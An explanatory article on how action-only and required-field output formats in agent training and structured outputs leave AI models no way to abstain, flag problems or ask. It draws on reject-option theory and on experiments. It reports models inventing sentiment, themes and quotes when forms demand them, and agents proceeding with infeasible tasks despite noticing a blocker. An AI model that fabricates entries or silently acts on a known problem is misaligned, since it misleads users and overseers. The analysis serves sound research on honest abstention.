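# Action-only output formats in reinforcement learning and the loss of ways to abstain, flag problems or ask

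## What does an agent that outputs only actions have no way to say?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers use this method to train robots and to turn language models into agents, which carry out tasks by clicking through software, calling other programs or filling in forms. Some agents work in an action-only format, in which a program parses everything the agent outputs as a step in the task, and nobody reads or scores any free text. This works well when the task contains no mistakes. When it does contain one, a person in the same position would mention it, but the agent may have no way to do so.

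### Policies, actions and rewards

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. In current systems, it is a neural network. The action space is the set of actions available to the agent. After each action, the environment, such as a game, a desktop computer or a kitchen, returns a new state and a numerical reward. An episode is one attempt at a task, lasting until the task ends or the agent reaches a step limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the policy in *RAGEN*, a training system for language-model agents, as a_t ~ π_θ(· | s_t, τ_<t). The policy π, with parameters θ, draws the action at step t from the current state s_t and the history τ up to that point. Training looks for the parameters that maximise the expected total reward of an episode, J(θ) = E[R(τ)].

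Apart from a few technical terms that keep training stable, only what counts toward the reward R shapes the policy. One of the RAGEN environments is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull them back. The agent earns 10 points for solving the puzzle and 1 for each box on a target. It loses 1 for each box off target and 0.1 for every action. Once the agent has pushed a box into the wrong corner, the puzzle has no solution. The agent has no move for reporting this and would earn no reward for doing so, so it can only keep moving, losing 0.1 points each time, until it reaches the limit.

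A language model produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It becomes an agent when a program around it (the harness) reads the tokens, matches some of them to a permitted action, carries out the action and feeds the result back as new input. The agent's action space is therefore the set of actions the harness accepts. The model can still produce the sentence "this cannot work", but a harness that finds no action in the sentence will discard it or return an error. During training, the harness may also deduct points. Wang and colleagues, for example, subtract 0.1 when an output lacks the required structure.

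### Four messages

Suppose an employee asks a shop's refund agent to refund order 48213, but no order has that number. The agent may need to report that the task is ill-posed ("there is no order 48213") or express doubt ("this could be a slip for 48231, but I am not certain"). It may need to ask which order the employee means, which only makes sense if someone answers before it continues. Or it may need to decline to issue a refund because there is no matching order.

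These messages suit different problems. An ill-posed task may still be possible. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a request can have several reasonable readings, all of which the assistant could carry out. If the employee writes "refund her last order" and the customer placed two that day, the agent could refund either one, but one of those refunds would be wrong. It would be false to report the task as impossible, and asking which order the employee meant would resolve the ambiguity. Other tasks fail because the agent lacks the means to complete them. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates such cases by removing the tools that every successful run of a task has used.

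It also matters when the agent can object. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates tasks whose blocker is visible in the instructions or the starting state from "traps", where the agent can discover the blocker only during the work. An order that exists but turns out to have no payment on record would be a trap. An agent that can object only before it starts can't flag these blockers when it finds them.

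Most research on this behaviour calls it abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and treats it as a spectrum that includes partial abstention, where a model expresses doubt but still answers. For a query x and a candidate response y, the survey defines a function r(x, y) that runs from 0 (answer) to 1 (abstain fully). The function depends on three scores: a(x), how answerable the query is; c(x, y), how confident the model is in the response; and h, how well the query and response fit human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. For cases in between, the designer chooses how to combine the scores.

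The three scores correspond closely to the first, second and fourth of the refund agent's messages. Asking has no score of its own. The survey also assumes that the model can write text. Its five kinds of abstention expression, from "cannot assist" to a refusal for lack of knowledge, are all things a chatbot writes. An agent that stops work and gives the reason has abstained, but an agent can also stop without telling anyone why, and the employee waiting for the refund cannot tell this silent stop from a crash. Wen and colleagues also exclude ignoring or reframing the question, which they count as a failure to follow instructions, so an agent that quietly refunds order 48231 instead has not abstained by their standard.

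### What each format can carry

The table lists the main output formats, with the refund task as the example. The first row uses a hypothetical robot arm at the shop's till.

| Output format | Sample output | Messages it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | `[0.02, -0.11, 0.00, 0.35, 0.00, 0.00, 1]` | None; standing still is a silent stop |
| Fixed list of clicks and keys | `left_click(412, 530)` | None; idling is a silent stop |
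| The same list with an escape option | `FAIL` | "This cannot be done", without the reason |
| Forced tool call, all fields required | `issue_refund(order_id="48213", amount=59.90)` | None; every valid output is a refund |
| Form with an optional field for problems | `infeasible_reason="no order 48213"` | Ill-posed, and doubt if the wording allows it; no question, since no reply comes |
| Tool call with a tool for questions | `ask_user(question="Which order do you mean?")` | A question, which can also convey the fault or the doubt |
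| Tool call with free text beside it | "I can't find order 48213, so I have not paid anything." | All four, if a person reads the text |
| Reasoning trace, then an action | Trace: "No such order. Probably a typo." Action: `issue_refund(order_id="48213", amount=59.90)` | None, if nobody reads or scores the trace |

An agent with a keyboard can type a sentence into any text box on the screen, but this communicates something only if someone reads it, and no one reads a complaint typed into a shop's search field. A form that requires an order number is more restrictive, because the agent cannot leave the field blank. Experiments on form-filling examine what models write in such a field when they don't know the answer.

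Small additions to an output format can let an agent flag problems or ask questions. *CURA* (2026), a system that raises alarms about computer-use agents, has a planning form with an optional field named infeasible_reason. The planner is instructed to fill it in when the software seems unable to do the task, but still to write a best-effort plan, which a second component then attempts. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) adds an ask_user tool to the tool-call format, and the tool's only required field is the question. A simulated user replies with the information that the experimenters had removed from the task.

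An escape option can be deliberately narrow. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, the agent may output DONE, WAIT or FAIL besides its ordinary actions. The prompt reserves FAIL for tasks "proven impossible", tells the agent to persist by default and requires it to try at least two distinct workflows before giving up. These rules are a sensible guard against quitting early, but they give the agent no way to express doubt, and the user can't learn from FAIL alone which order number to correct.

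### A published action list

A recent example is *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains vision-language models to operate an Ubuntu desktop by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result and gives the score. Its best model completes 68.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard benchmark of desktop work. The paper lists sixteen actions for OSWorld: nine for the mouse, three for the keyboard, one for scrolling, and three that take a screenshot, wait or return the cursor position. None of them is for finishing, failing or asking, and the system prompt includes the instruction "DO NOT ask users for clarification during task execution". For a second benchmark, ScienceBoard, the paper adds actions to signal completion, submit a computed answer and write a file.

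It is less clear whether the agent can also end an OSWorld episode with text, because Lv and colleagues do not describe how such an episode ends. They apply a penalty of 0.2 when the agent fails to finish within 50 turns, so there must be some way to end the episode earlier, and the likeliest is a turn with text and no action. The printed list may also be incomplete, since the prompt mentions a bash tool that the list lacks. The benchmark itself does let an agent give up on a task. In *run autoglm*, a script for running one agent on OSWorld, the environment accepts WAIT, FAIL and DONE as special actions, and FAIL ends the episode. This exit is useful because, according to the research group Epoch AI, about 8% of OSWorld's 361 tasks are impossible by design, and the expected response is to state that they are infeasible. This agent is therefore not a proven case of a model with no way to abandon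 a task.

The reward is better documented and matters more. A judge program checks the final state of the machine, for instance whether all the text in a document has the requested style, and in the published example it returns 1 or 0. Nothing the agent writes about the task affects this score. On an impossible task, an agent that gave up in time would presumably score 0 and one that continued to the limit would score 0.2 less, so training would favour stopping but would not favour explaining why over stopping silently.

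The training set also contains few tasks with a problem to report, which is a side effect of screening. Before a task enters the pool, one model checks whether the instruction is unambiguous and another attempts the task to see whether the goal is reachable. This screening is sensible because the training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task and learns nothing when all eight score the same.

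Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the agents in *ScaleCUA*, an unrelated project with the same name, on recorded examples, with an action list that includes response(answer) and terminate(status). They left out examples of refusal because these might bias the model towards refusing in complex scenes and make it explore less. Their models scored 0.0 at all three sizes on the refusal part of OSWorld-G, a test of locating elements on a screen. The omission may not be the cause, since the Qwen2.5-VL models they started from also scored 0.0, and JEDI-7B, whose developers supplied the refusal examples that were left out, reached only 7.4. The test covers locating elements and not whole tasks, so it does not measure how the agents use terminate.

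### Three causes of silence

When the refund agent pays out on an order that does not exist, there are three possible causes, each needing a different fix. The format may have no channel, meaning a part of the output where the agent can comment on the task and where someone reads or scores the comment. The channel may exist but using it may never earn reward, so training gives the agent no reason to use it. Or the model may not have detected that the order is missing, so it has nothing to report. Adding a field addresses the first cause but does little for the other two.

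An instruction can also stop an agent from asking questions that its output format would allow. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* gives the prompts used to test the company's computer-using agent. One of them forbids the agent to ask the user any question if it meets a problem, but lets it answer "N/A" for tasks it believes impossible. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes the prompt for Operator, the product built on that agent, as requiring the user's confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase or a deletion. A benchmark result obtained under the first prompt is weak evidence about how often the agent would consult a user under the second.

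Agents also fail to report problems when they have a way to do so. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes tasks that name a field, product or repository that does not exist, much like the refund case. In all of these scenarios the agent can report that the task is infeasible, message the user, or stop and report the problem, yet agents frequently ignore the signs and carry on as if the task were feasible. The lack of a way to report problems therefore can't explain these failures, but the results don't show whether the models overlooked the problem or noticed it and went ahead.

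To tell whether an agent missed a problem or noticed it and acted anyway, an experimenter has to measure the agent's belief separately from its behaviour. *Agentic Self-Awareness* uses a separate read-only probe that asks the agent to rate the task's feasibility from 0 to 1, and compares the rating with what the agent does. If the agent rates an impossible task at 1 and proceeds, it has not noticed the blocker. A rating near 0 shows that it noticed and proceeded anyway, which suggests that the reward or the instructions led it to do so. However, asking about feasibility may draw the agent's attention to a problem it would otherwise have missed.

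A reasoning trace, the text that many models write before they act, is a channel for reporting problems only if a user, a monitor or a scoring program reads it, and often none of them does. In RAGEN, the model writes its reasoning in one marked block and its action in another, and the environment executes only the action. The reward depends on the outcome and a small penalty for missing markers, so the model is not penalized for leaving the reasoning block empty. Over 200 training steps on Sokoban, the average trace shrank from 307 tokens to about 90, and some traces that earned high rewards were incoherent. A refund agent could write "order 48213 does not exist" in its trace and then issue the refund, and the employee would see only the refund. In that case the trace is mainly useful to researchers, who can treat its mention of the missing order as fairly good evidence that the model noticed.

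## When is declining, asking or stopping the better choice?

A refund agent that notices something odd about an order must choose between paying, declining and asking. Declining is not always right, because many doubtful orders are genuine and the customer is waiting for the money. Selective prediction, the theory of systems that may decline some inputs to make fewer errors on the rest, gives a rule for this choice. The rule comes from work on machines that read characters, several decades before language models.

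### Chow's reject rule

In 1957 Chow worked out the optimal design for a character-recognition system whose signal and noise statistics are known. The design has one output channel for each character and an extra one for rejection. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimal rule for rejecting and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970) states the rule as finding the most probable class and rejecting the input if that class's probability is below a threshold t. The value of t depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

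Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give a more general form. Let ℓ(y, ŷ) be the loss from predicting ŷ when the truth is y, and let ε be the cost of rejecting. For an input x, the lowest expected loss the system can achieve by predicting is

ρ(x) = min over ŷ of Σ_y p(y | x) ℓ(y, ŷ).

The system should predict if ρ(x) is below ε and reject if it is above. When every error has a loss of 1, ρ(x) equals 1 minus the largest class probability, so the system predicts only if that probability exceeds 1 − ε.

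*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule can work with much less. With two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, the system predicts the positive class whenever that class's probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96, so it only has to know which side of the threshold a case falls on. For an order that is missing from the shop's database, a rough estimate is enough.

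### Risk and coverage

A system that rejects everything makes no errors, so the error rate alone is a poor measure. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use two quantities. Their selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f makes the prediction and g(x), a number from 0 to 1, is the probability that the system answers input x at all. Coverage is the expected share of inputs answered, and risk is the average loss on those inputs:

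Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

An agent that handles 80 of 100 refund requests and gets 8 of them wrong has a coverage of 0.8 and a risk of 0.1. Lowering risk usually lowers coverage too, and can reduce it to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener study how many inputs a system can answer if it must never err, in a noise-free setting where some candidate classifier is perfect. Their best strategy rejects any input on which the candidates that fit the training data disagree. With a finite set of candidates, the rejected share shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number of training examples m grows. With infinitely many, as with linear classifiers, some data distributions force the system to reject everything. If a developer requires an agent to make no errors, the agent may therefore never act.

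Designers often can't put a number on the harm of a rejection, for instance when errors lose money and rejections annoy customers. They can instead set a maximum risk and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems are solved by rejecting cases whose expected loss is above a threshold and deciding at random for cases exactly on it. A limit on rejections is also useful when the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the rejected cases, a situation *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes. For example, a shop may have one employee who can review only 20 doubtful orders a day.

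A system can also learn when to reject. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained an image classifier with three outputs. One predicts the class and another gives a selection score, and the network answers only if the score is above 0.5. The third classifies every image, but only during training, so that the network does not specialise in a subset of images before it has learned useful features. For a target coverage c, the training loss for the first two outputs is

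average loss on accepted images + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²,

so the network pays a penalty if it rejects too much. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam in which students may choose five questions out of ten. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network trained to reject images had an error of 6.79% when it classified every image and 0.32% when it classified 70% of them. An ordinary network that rejected images when its highest class probability was low reached 0.42%. Most of the improvement came from allowing rejection, and training for it added a little more. This is a reason to give agents an escape option even before retraining them, although an agent may not produce a usable confidence score with every prediction, as an image classifier does.

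### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a correct result earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns −L and abstaining earns r. If the agent's chance of being right is p, acting is worth

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

This exceeds r only when

p > (r + L) / (1 + L).

With r = 0 and L = 1, the agent should act only if it is more likely right than wrong. With L = 3, its chance of being right must be above 75%. With L = 0, acting is worth p, so a guess is never worse than abstaining and is better if it has any chance of success. Benchmarks that give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else have r = 0 and L = 0.

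Adding the same amount to all three rewards, or multiplying them by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged, so several scoring rules that look different are equivalent. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which puts the threshold at τ. At τ = 0.85, the reward is 0.15 for a correct answer and −0.85 for a wrong one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, under which a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, so the threshold is t. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, and uses these rewards to train models as well as to grade them.

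The reward for abstaining, r, matters as much as the penalty for an error, L. If a checking program marks the reply "there is no order 48213" as a failed task, abstaining earns the same as an error (r = −L). The threshold is then 0 however large L is, so raising the penalty does not encourage abstention.

### What removing the option costs

Suppose the refund agent receives 100 requests. Eighty are sound, and it has a 90% chance of completing each one successfully. The other 20 are for orders that don't exist. With L = 1 and r = 0, each sound request is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, or 64 in total. An agent that recognises the other 20 and can decline them scores 0 on those and finishes with 64. An agent whose every valid output is a refund loses a point on each and finishes with 44. Its coverage is 1 instead of 0.8, but its risk is 28% instead of 10%.

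| Penalty L | Threshold (r = 0) | Score with the option | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 64 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 48 | −12 |

Removing the option lowers the score on every impossible task by r + L. For a developer who counts only successes, r and L are both 0, so an action-only format will seem to do no harm.

An agent with the option to decline can also score 44. If the checker counts abstentions as errors, the agent scores 44 whether or not it declines the impossible requests. If the agent wrongly believes that every request has a 90% chance of success, it never declines and also scores 44. The same score can therefore come from having no way to decline, a reward that gives no credit for abstaining, or a failure to notice that some requests are impossible.

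Declining too often can also cancel the benefit. The agent forfeits 0.8 points for each sound request it declines. If it catches all 20 impossible requests but also declines 25 sound ones, its score returns to 44. If it catches only ten, declining more than 12 sound ones puts its score below 44.

### When a question is worth asking

Unlike declining, asking a question can raise the agent's chance of success. In the example of the customer who placed two orders in one day, an agent that doesn't ask has a 50% chance of refunding the right one. At L = 1, acting without asking is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the employee's answer raises the chance to 90%, acting is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is below 0.8 on the reward scale.

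This is an example of the value of information, the extra utility an agent can expect from knowing something before it decides. According to the textbook section *The Value of Information and Control*, this value is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. It is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. Asking whether the customer is annoyed has no value if the answer doesn't affect which order the agent refunds.

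The gain from asking depends on the agent's best alternative. At L = 3, guessing between the two orders is worth −1 and acting after the answer is worth 0.6. Asking therefore adds 0.6 if the agent can decline for a reward of 0, and 1.6 if it would otherwise have to guess. A tool for asking questions is most valuable in a format that gives the agent no other way to avoid guessing.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the calculation into a procedure for language-model agents. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible replies and revises its probabilities for each one. It can then work out how good its best action would be after each reply. The value of a question q is

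VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) · V(beliefs after reply y) − V(current beliefs),

where V is the expected utility of the best action. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost c of bothering the user, and acts when no question is worth more than c.

An agent that asks whenever its confidence is low ignores the stakes. A 60% chance of being right may be enough for guessing an animal in a game but too low for a medical diagnosis. Dong and colleagues tested their procedure on these two tasks and on flight booking and online shopping with details removed from the request. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. However, the procedure considers only questions with a fixed set of answers and looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only together with another. It also relies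 on the model's own estimates of what the user wants and how they will reply.

### Stopping partway

An agent's chance of success can also change while it works. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study this in models that write long solutions to mathematics problems. They give the model an extra token, ⊥, which ends the attempt and earns a fixed reward, r⊥. This reward represents the value of what happens next, such as handing the problem to a human expert or a stronger model. A completed solution earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

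At any point, the value V of carrying on to the end is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the text so far. Davidov and colleagues' rule is to stop as soon as V falls below r⊥. The argument for stopping follows Chow's. If the model stops now with probability q, its expected reward is

q · r⊥ + (1 − q) · C,

where C is the expected reward from continuing. This is a straight line in q, so the best choice is always to stop for certain or to continue for certain, depending on which of r⊥ and C is larger. To apply the rule with rewards of 1, −L and r, one sets r⊥ = (r + L)/(1 + L).

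V and C differ because an agent that continues can still stop later. Davidov and colleagues prove that, if V is known exactly, their rule does at least as well as always finishing, and at least as well as deciding from the problem statement alone. The rule can do worse than a single check at a later point, because a solution that looks hopeless early on sometimes recovers. They call this the "option value of waiting".

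Waiting matters even more for an agent that can look things up. Suppose r⊥ is 0.5 and the refund agent estimates a 45% chance of success before it checks the database. Stopping now earns 0.5. If the agent can check without a penalty, it is equally likely to find that the order exists, which raises the chance of success to 90%, or that it doesn't, which lowers the chance to 0. Checking first, then stopping if the order doesn't exist, earns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. A low chance of success is a good reason to stop only when no easy check could change it. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is the best possible, but only for a model that already completes solutions as well as any model could.

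In the experiments, a small separate network chooses ⊥ for the model. After each token, it estimates V from the model's internal state and stops the attempt if the estimate is too low. Phi-3-mini solved 16% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. When the network stopped 90% of the attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. Evidence that appears during an attempt is clearly useful, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong even when only 10% of attempts were completed.

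### Actions that cannot be undone

Stopping helps only if it comes before the damage. Once the agent has sent money that nobody can recover, it has lost L whether it continues or stops. In the example with 100 requests, suppose the agent recognises all 20 missing orders but notices ten of them only after paying. It scores 64 − 10 = 54, the same as if it had never noticed those ten. A late report can still help if someone can recall the payment or prevent the next one, but then the loss was partly reversible. The agent therefore needs an escape option before the first irreversible step, and any easy check should come before that step too.

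Irreversible errors are also a problem for learning. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful, and that trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible. Otherwise, a learner may have to take a disastrous action to find out that it is disastrous. The paper recommends that systems in high-stakes uses have a designated supervisor they can ask for help.

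Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that a mentor's help can be enough for a learner to learn safely when some mistakes are irreversible. The learner asks the mentor questions and applies the answers to similar situations. Under standard assumptions, both its regret (the total reward it loses compared with a benchmark policy) and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of steps. The learner therefore needs the mentor less and less often.

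A capable mentor may be expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner with nobody to ask. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner should be cautious when an input looks unfamiliar. Stopping silently can protect it from disaster, but doesn't teach it what to do next. If every input is far from anything it knows, the learner has no safe way to discover when acting is worthwhile, and no algorithm can keep its regret low.

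### Known odds, a known cost and someone to tell

The threshold gives the right decision only if the agent has a usable estimate of its chance of success, knows how bad an error would be and uses both to decide. Moon tested these steps separately on 12 versions of small open models with short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by only −0.8 percentage points. The threshold also had little effect when the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was correct, so poor self-knowledge can't fully explain why the models barely responded to it.

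A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that ten models from 2025 hardly changed how often they abstained as the stated penalty for errors rose to 100 times the reward for a correct answer. On a very hard exam with penalties of at least 10 times the reward, applying the optimal rule to each model's stated confidence improved every score. All ten still scored below 0, the score for never answering, so their stated confidence was also too high. In Moon's experiments, an external threshold did well at 0.5 when Moon had calibrated it on the test questions themselves. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another, it did worse at 0.75 than always abstaining. An agent that moves to unfamiliar software might face the same problem.

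The reward for abstaining also depends on who receives the message. Suppose an employee reads "no order 48213" and supplies the right number half the time, and the agent then succeeds 90% of the time, as usual. At L = 1, flagging is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, ignoring the employee's time. The total for the 100 requests rises from 64 to 72, and the chance of success above which the agent should pay without flagging rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If nobody reads the message, flagging is worth no more than stopping silently.

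## What does a model do when the required format has no place for "I don't know"?

Suppose the shop also has a language model fill in a form after every support call, with the customer's mood, the main complaints and a typical quote. If the recording of a call is missing, the model can't know any of these. Several experiments give a model the same unanswerable input, vary the required output format and compare what the model writes. The model's weights stay fixed, so extra training can't explain a difference between formats. The model's reaction to a form still depends on how its developer trained it, but the comparison shows the effect of having no place to say "I don't know".

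### How a form becomes compulsory

A developer describes the form in a schema, which lists the fields and what each may contain. A field can hold free text (a string), a list of items, or one value from a closed list such as "positive", "negative" and "mixed". When the schema appears only in the prompt, the model can still write a sentence instead. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents this. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The decoder, the program that picks the token, sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero. A model with no evidence about the customer's mood then has to write one of the permitted moods.

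AI companies offer enforced formats as a standard feature because other programs can then read the output without errors. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* tells developers to mark every field as required, although a field can accept the value null, meaning empty. It warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, "which can result in hallucinations" when the input has nothing to do with the form, and suggests stating in the prompt what to return in that case. A model that refuses for safety reasons can do so in a separate field outside the schema, but a missing recording is not a safety matter. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, describes a tool that builds schemas from Java code and marks every field as required, even one the developer has declared optional, so developers can easily omit an escape option by accident.

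### The same question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tests 13 models on inputs that lack the information needed to answer. In the first set, the model has to describe how people are reacting to each of 40 social media posts on subjects such as health, finance and parenting. A typical post shows 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The second set has 20 support tickets that give the priority, the call length and the number of earlier contacts, but say "call audio not transcribed" where the customer's words should be.

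Each model answered in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of free text. The second was a form with an escape option in every field, either "insufficient_evidence" or null. The third was a form with no escape option that required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes, and a representative quote. Since no evidence exists, any concrete entry is a fabrication, so a simple program can score the forms. Scoring the free text required another language model as a judge, and a second judge from a different model family agreed with it in 93% of cases.

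The table shows how often each model made up a reaction, as a percentage of its trials on the social media posts. Each percentage comes from 40 trials, except for Opus, which had 53 for each form.

| Model | Free text | Form with escape option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
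| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 fabricated an answer once in 40 trials in free text, never with the escape option and every time with required fields. When the fields were required, it described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given. The model could detect that the evidence was missing, since it almost always reported this when the format allowed. This is good evidence that a format with no place to report missing evidence can be enough to stop a model from reporting it.

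The results for the nine open-weight models are harder to interpret. All nine fabricated in 100% of trials with required fields, but they also fabricated in 65% to 100% of free-text trials, with an average of 91%. The required form could therefore add only about nine percentage points on average. Most of these models fail to notice the missing evidence, or fail to mention it, in any format. The form had the clearest effect on Gemma 4 e4B, whose fabrication rate rose from 65% to 100%, and Mistral 7B, whose rate rose from 82% to 100%.

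A warning in the prompt may not prevent fabrication when a model has to fill in a form. Usman told the models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, which used free text, this cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it entered null everywhere. There were only ten trials per model, but the failure matters because a developer may test a warning in a chat window and then use the same prompt with a form.

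### Closed lists, free strings and broken forms

On the support tickets, GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials, and Usman broke down the last figure by field. The model chose a mood from the closed list in all 20 trials, typically "frustrated". It never made up a quote, writing "no quote available" instead. It invented complaints in three trials, and in the other 17 the mood was the only false entry. Unlike a closed list, a string has room for a disclaimer, so a model can use it to flag missing information even if nobody designed it for that.

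"Frustrated" is arguably a reasonable guess about a customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts, but the form gives the model no way to mark it as a guess. A program that counts frustrated customers will not read the disclaimer in the next field. Adding "unknown" to every closed list would at least let a model like GPT-5.5 answer honestly.

Some of the Claude models avoided fabricating by breaking the format. In all 40 trials on the posts, Haiku replied in prose, explaining why it could not fill in the required fields. Opus refused in 39 of 53. A program that expects a form would treat such a reply like a crash, so the explanation may never reach a person. On the tickets, Opus returned valid JSON, the usual machine-readable format for such forms, but with its own fields: a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A developer could write a program to pass these on.

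These models received the schema in a prompt, so they could depart from it. Usman used grammar-constrained decoding only with open-weight models, so the experiment doesn't show what Haiku would write if it had to follow the schema. The required form also made Haiku more honest than free text did, which no simple account of formats predicts. Having to supply a quote may have drawn its attention to the missing replies. Usman considers a similar explanation for Sonnet, which fabricated on 90% of the posts but refused on all 20 tickets. When a ticket included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so they were not refusing out of general caution.

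Model size does not explain these differences, since Sonnet fabricated far more often than Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models. Usman attributes them to training, which is plausible, but the experiment did not vary training. It was also run by a single author and covered only English and two kinds of input. The items come from templates, so 40 similar posts provide less evidence than 40 unrelated ones would. Usman reached the closed models through their developers' command-line programs, which may add hidden instructions. The GPT-5.5 result is too large for such details to explain easily, but the exact percentages may not carry over to other forms.

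### Escape options that go unused

GPT-5.5 always used the escape option and Opus used it in 91% of trials, but the open-weight models still fabricated in 60% to 100% of trials. Gemma 4 26B improved most, with its fabrication rate falling from 88% in free text to 60%. Usman also tested five other open-weight models under grammar-constrained decoding, with the escape option among the permitted values. In about 200 trials, they never used it for the sentiment, themes or quote fields. They used it 12 times in the field for how controversial the post was, in forms that already described a reaction in the other fields.

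Usman concludes that the models know about the option but decline to use it when that would mean giving up an answer. However, Qwen2.5 7B accounts for nine of the 12 uses and Llama 3.1 8B for the other three. The remaining three models never used the option, so they may not have recognized it. All five models had fabricated in at least 82% of free-text trials, so they may have missed the problem itself. Rewards during training can also teach a model not to abstain.

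Constrained decoding can make a model abstain less often, even when abstaining is a permitted output. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested this on three small Qwen3 models that had to choose one of ten tools or answer "None". The prompt was the same with and without the constraint, and half of the 400 questions had no suitable tool. On those questions, the smallest model correctly abstained 65% of the time when it wrote freely in English, but only 35.5% of the time when the decoder allowed just the ten names and "None". On the questions that had a suitable tool, the constraint raised its accuracy from 26% to 43%. Across the three models in English and Korean, the rate of correct abstention clearly fell in four of the six combinations and clearly rose in none.

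Suppose a model gives a 55% probability to starting the sentence "There is no suitable tool", 25% to the name of a tool and 20% to "None". Without a restriction on its output, it would decline. If the decoder forbids that sentence, the most likely remaining start is the tool's name. Lee measured how much probability models had placed on forbidden first tokens. In an exploratory analysis, this amount strongly predicted how much harm the restriction did, but only above about 48%.

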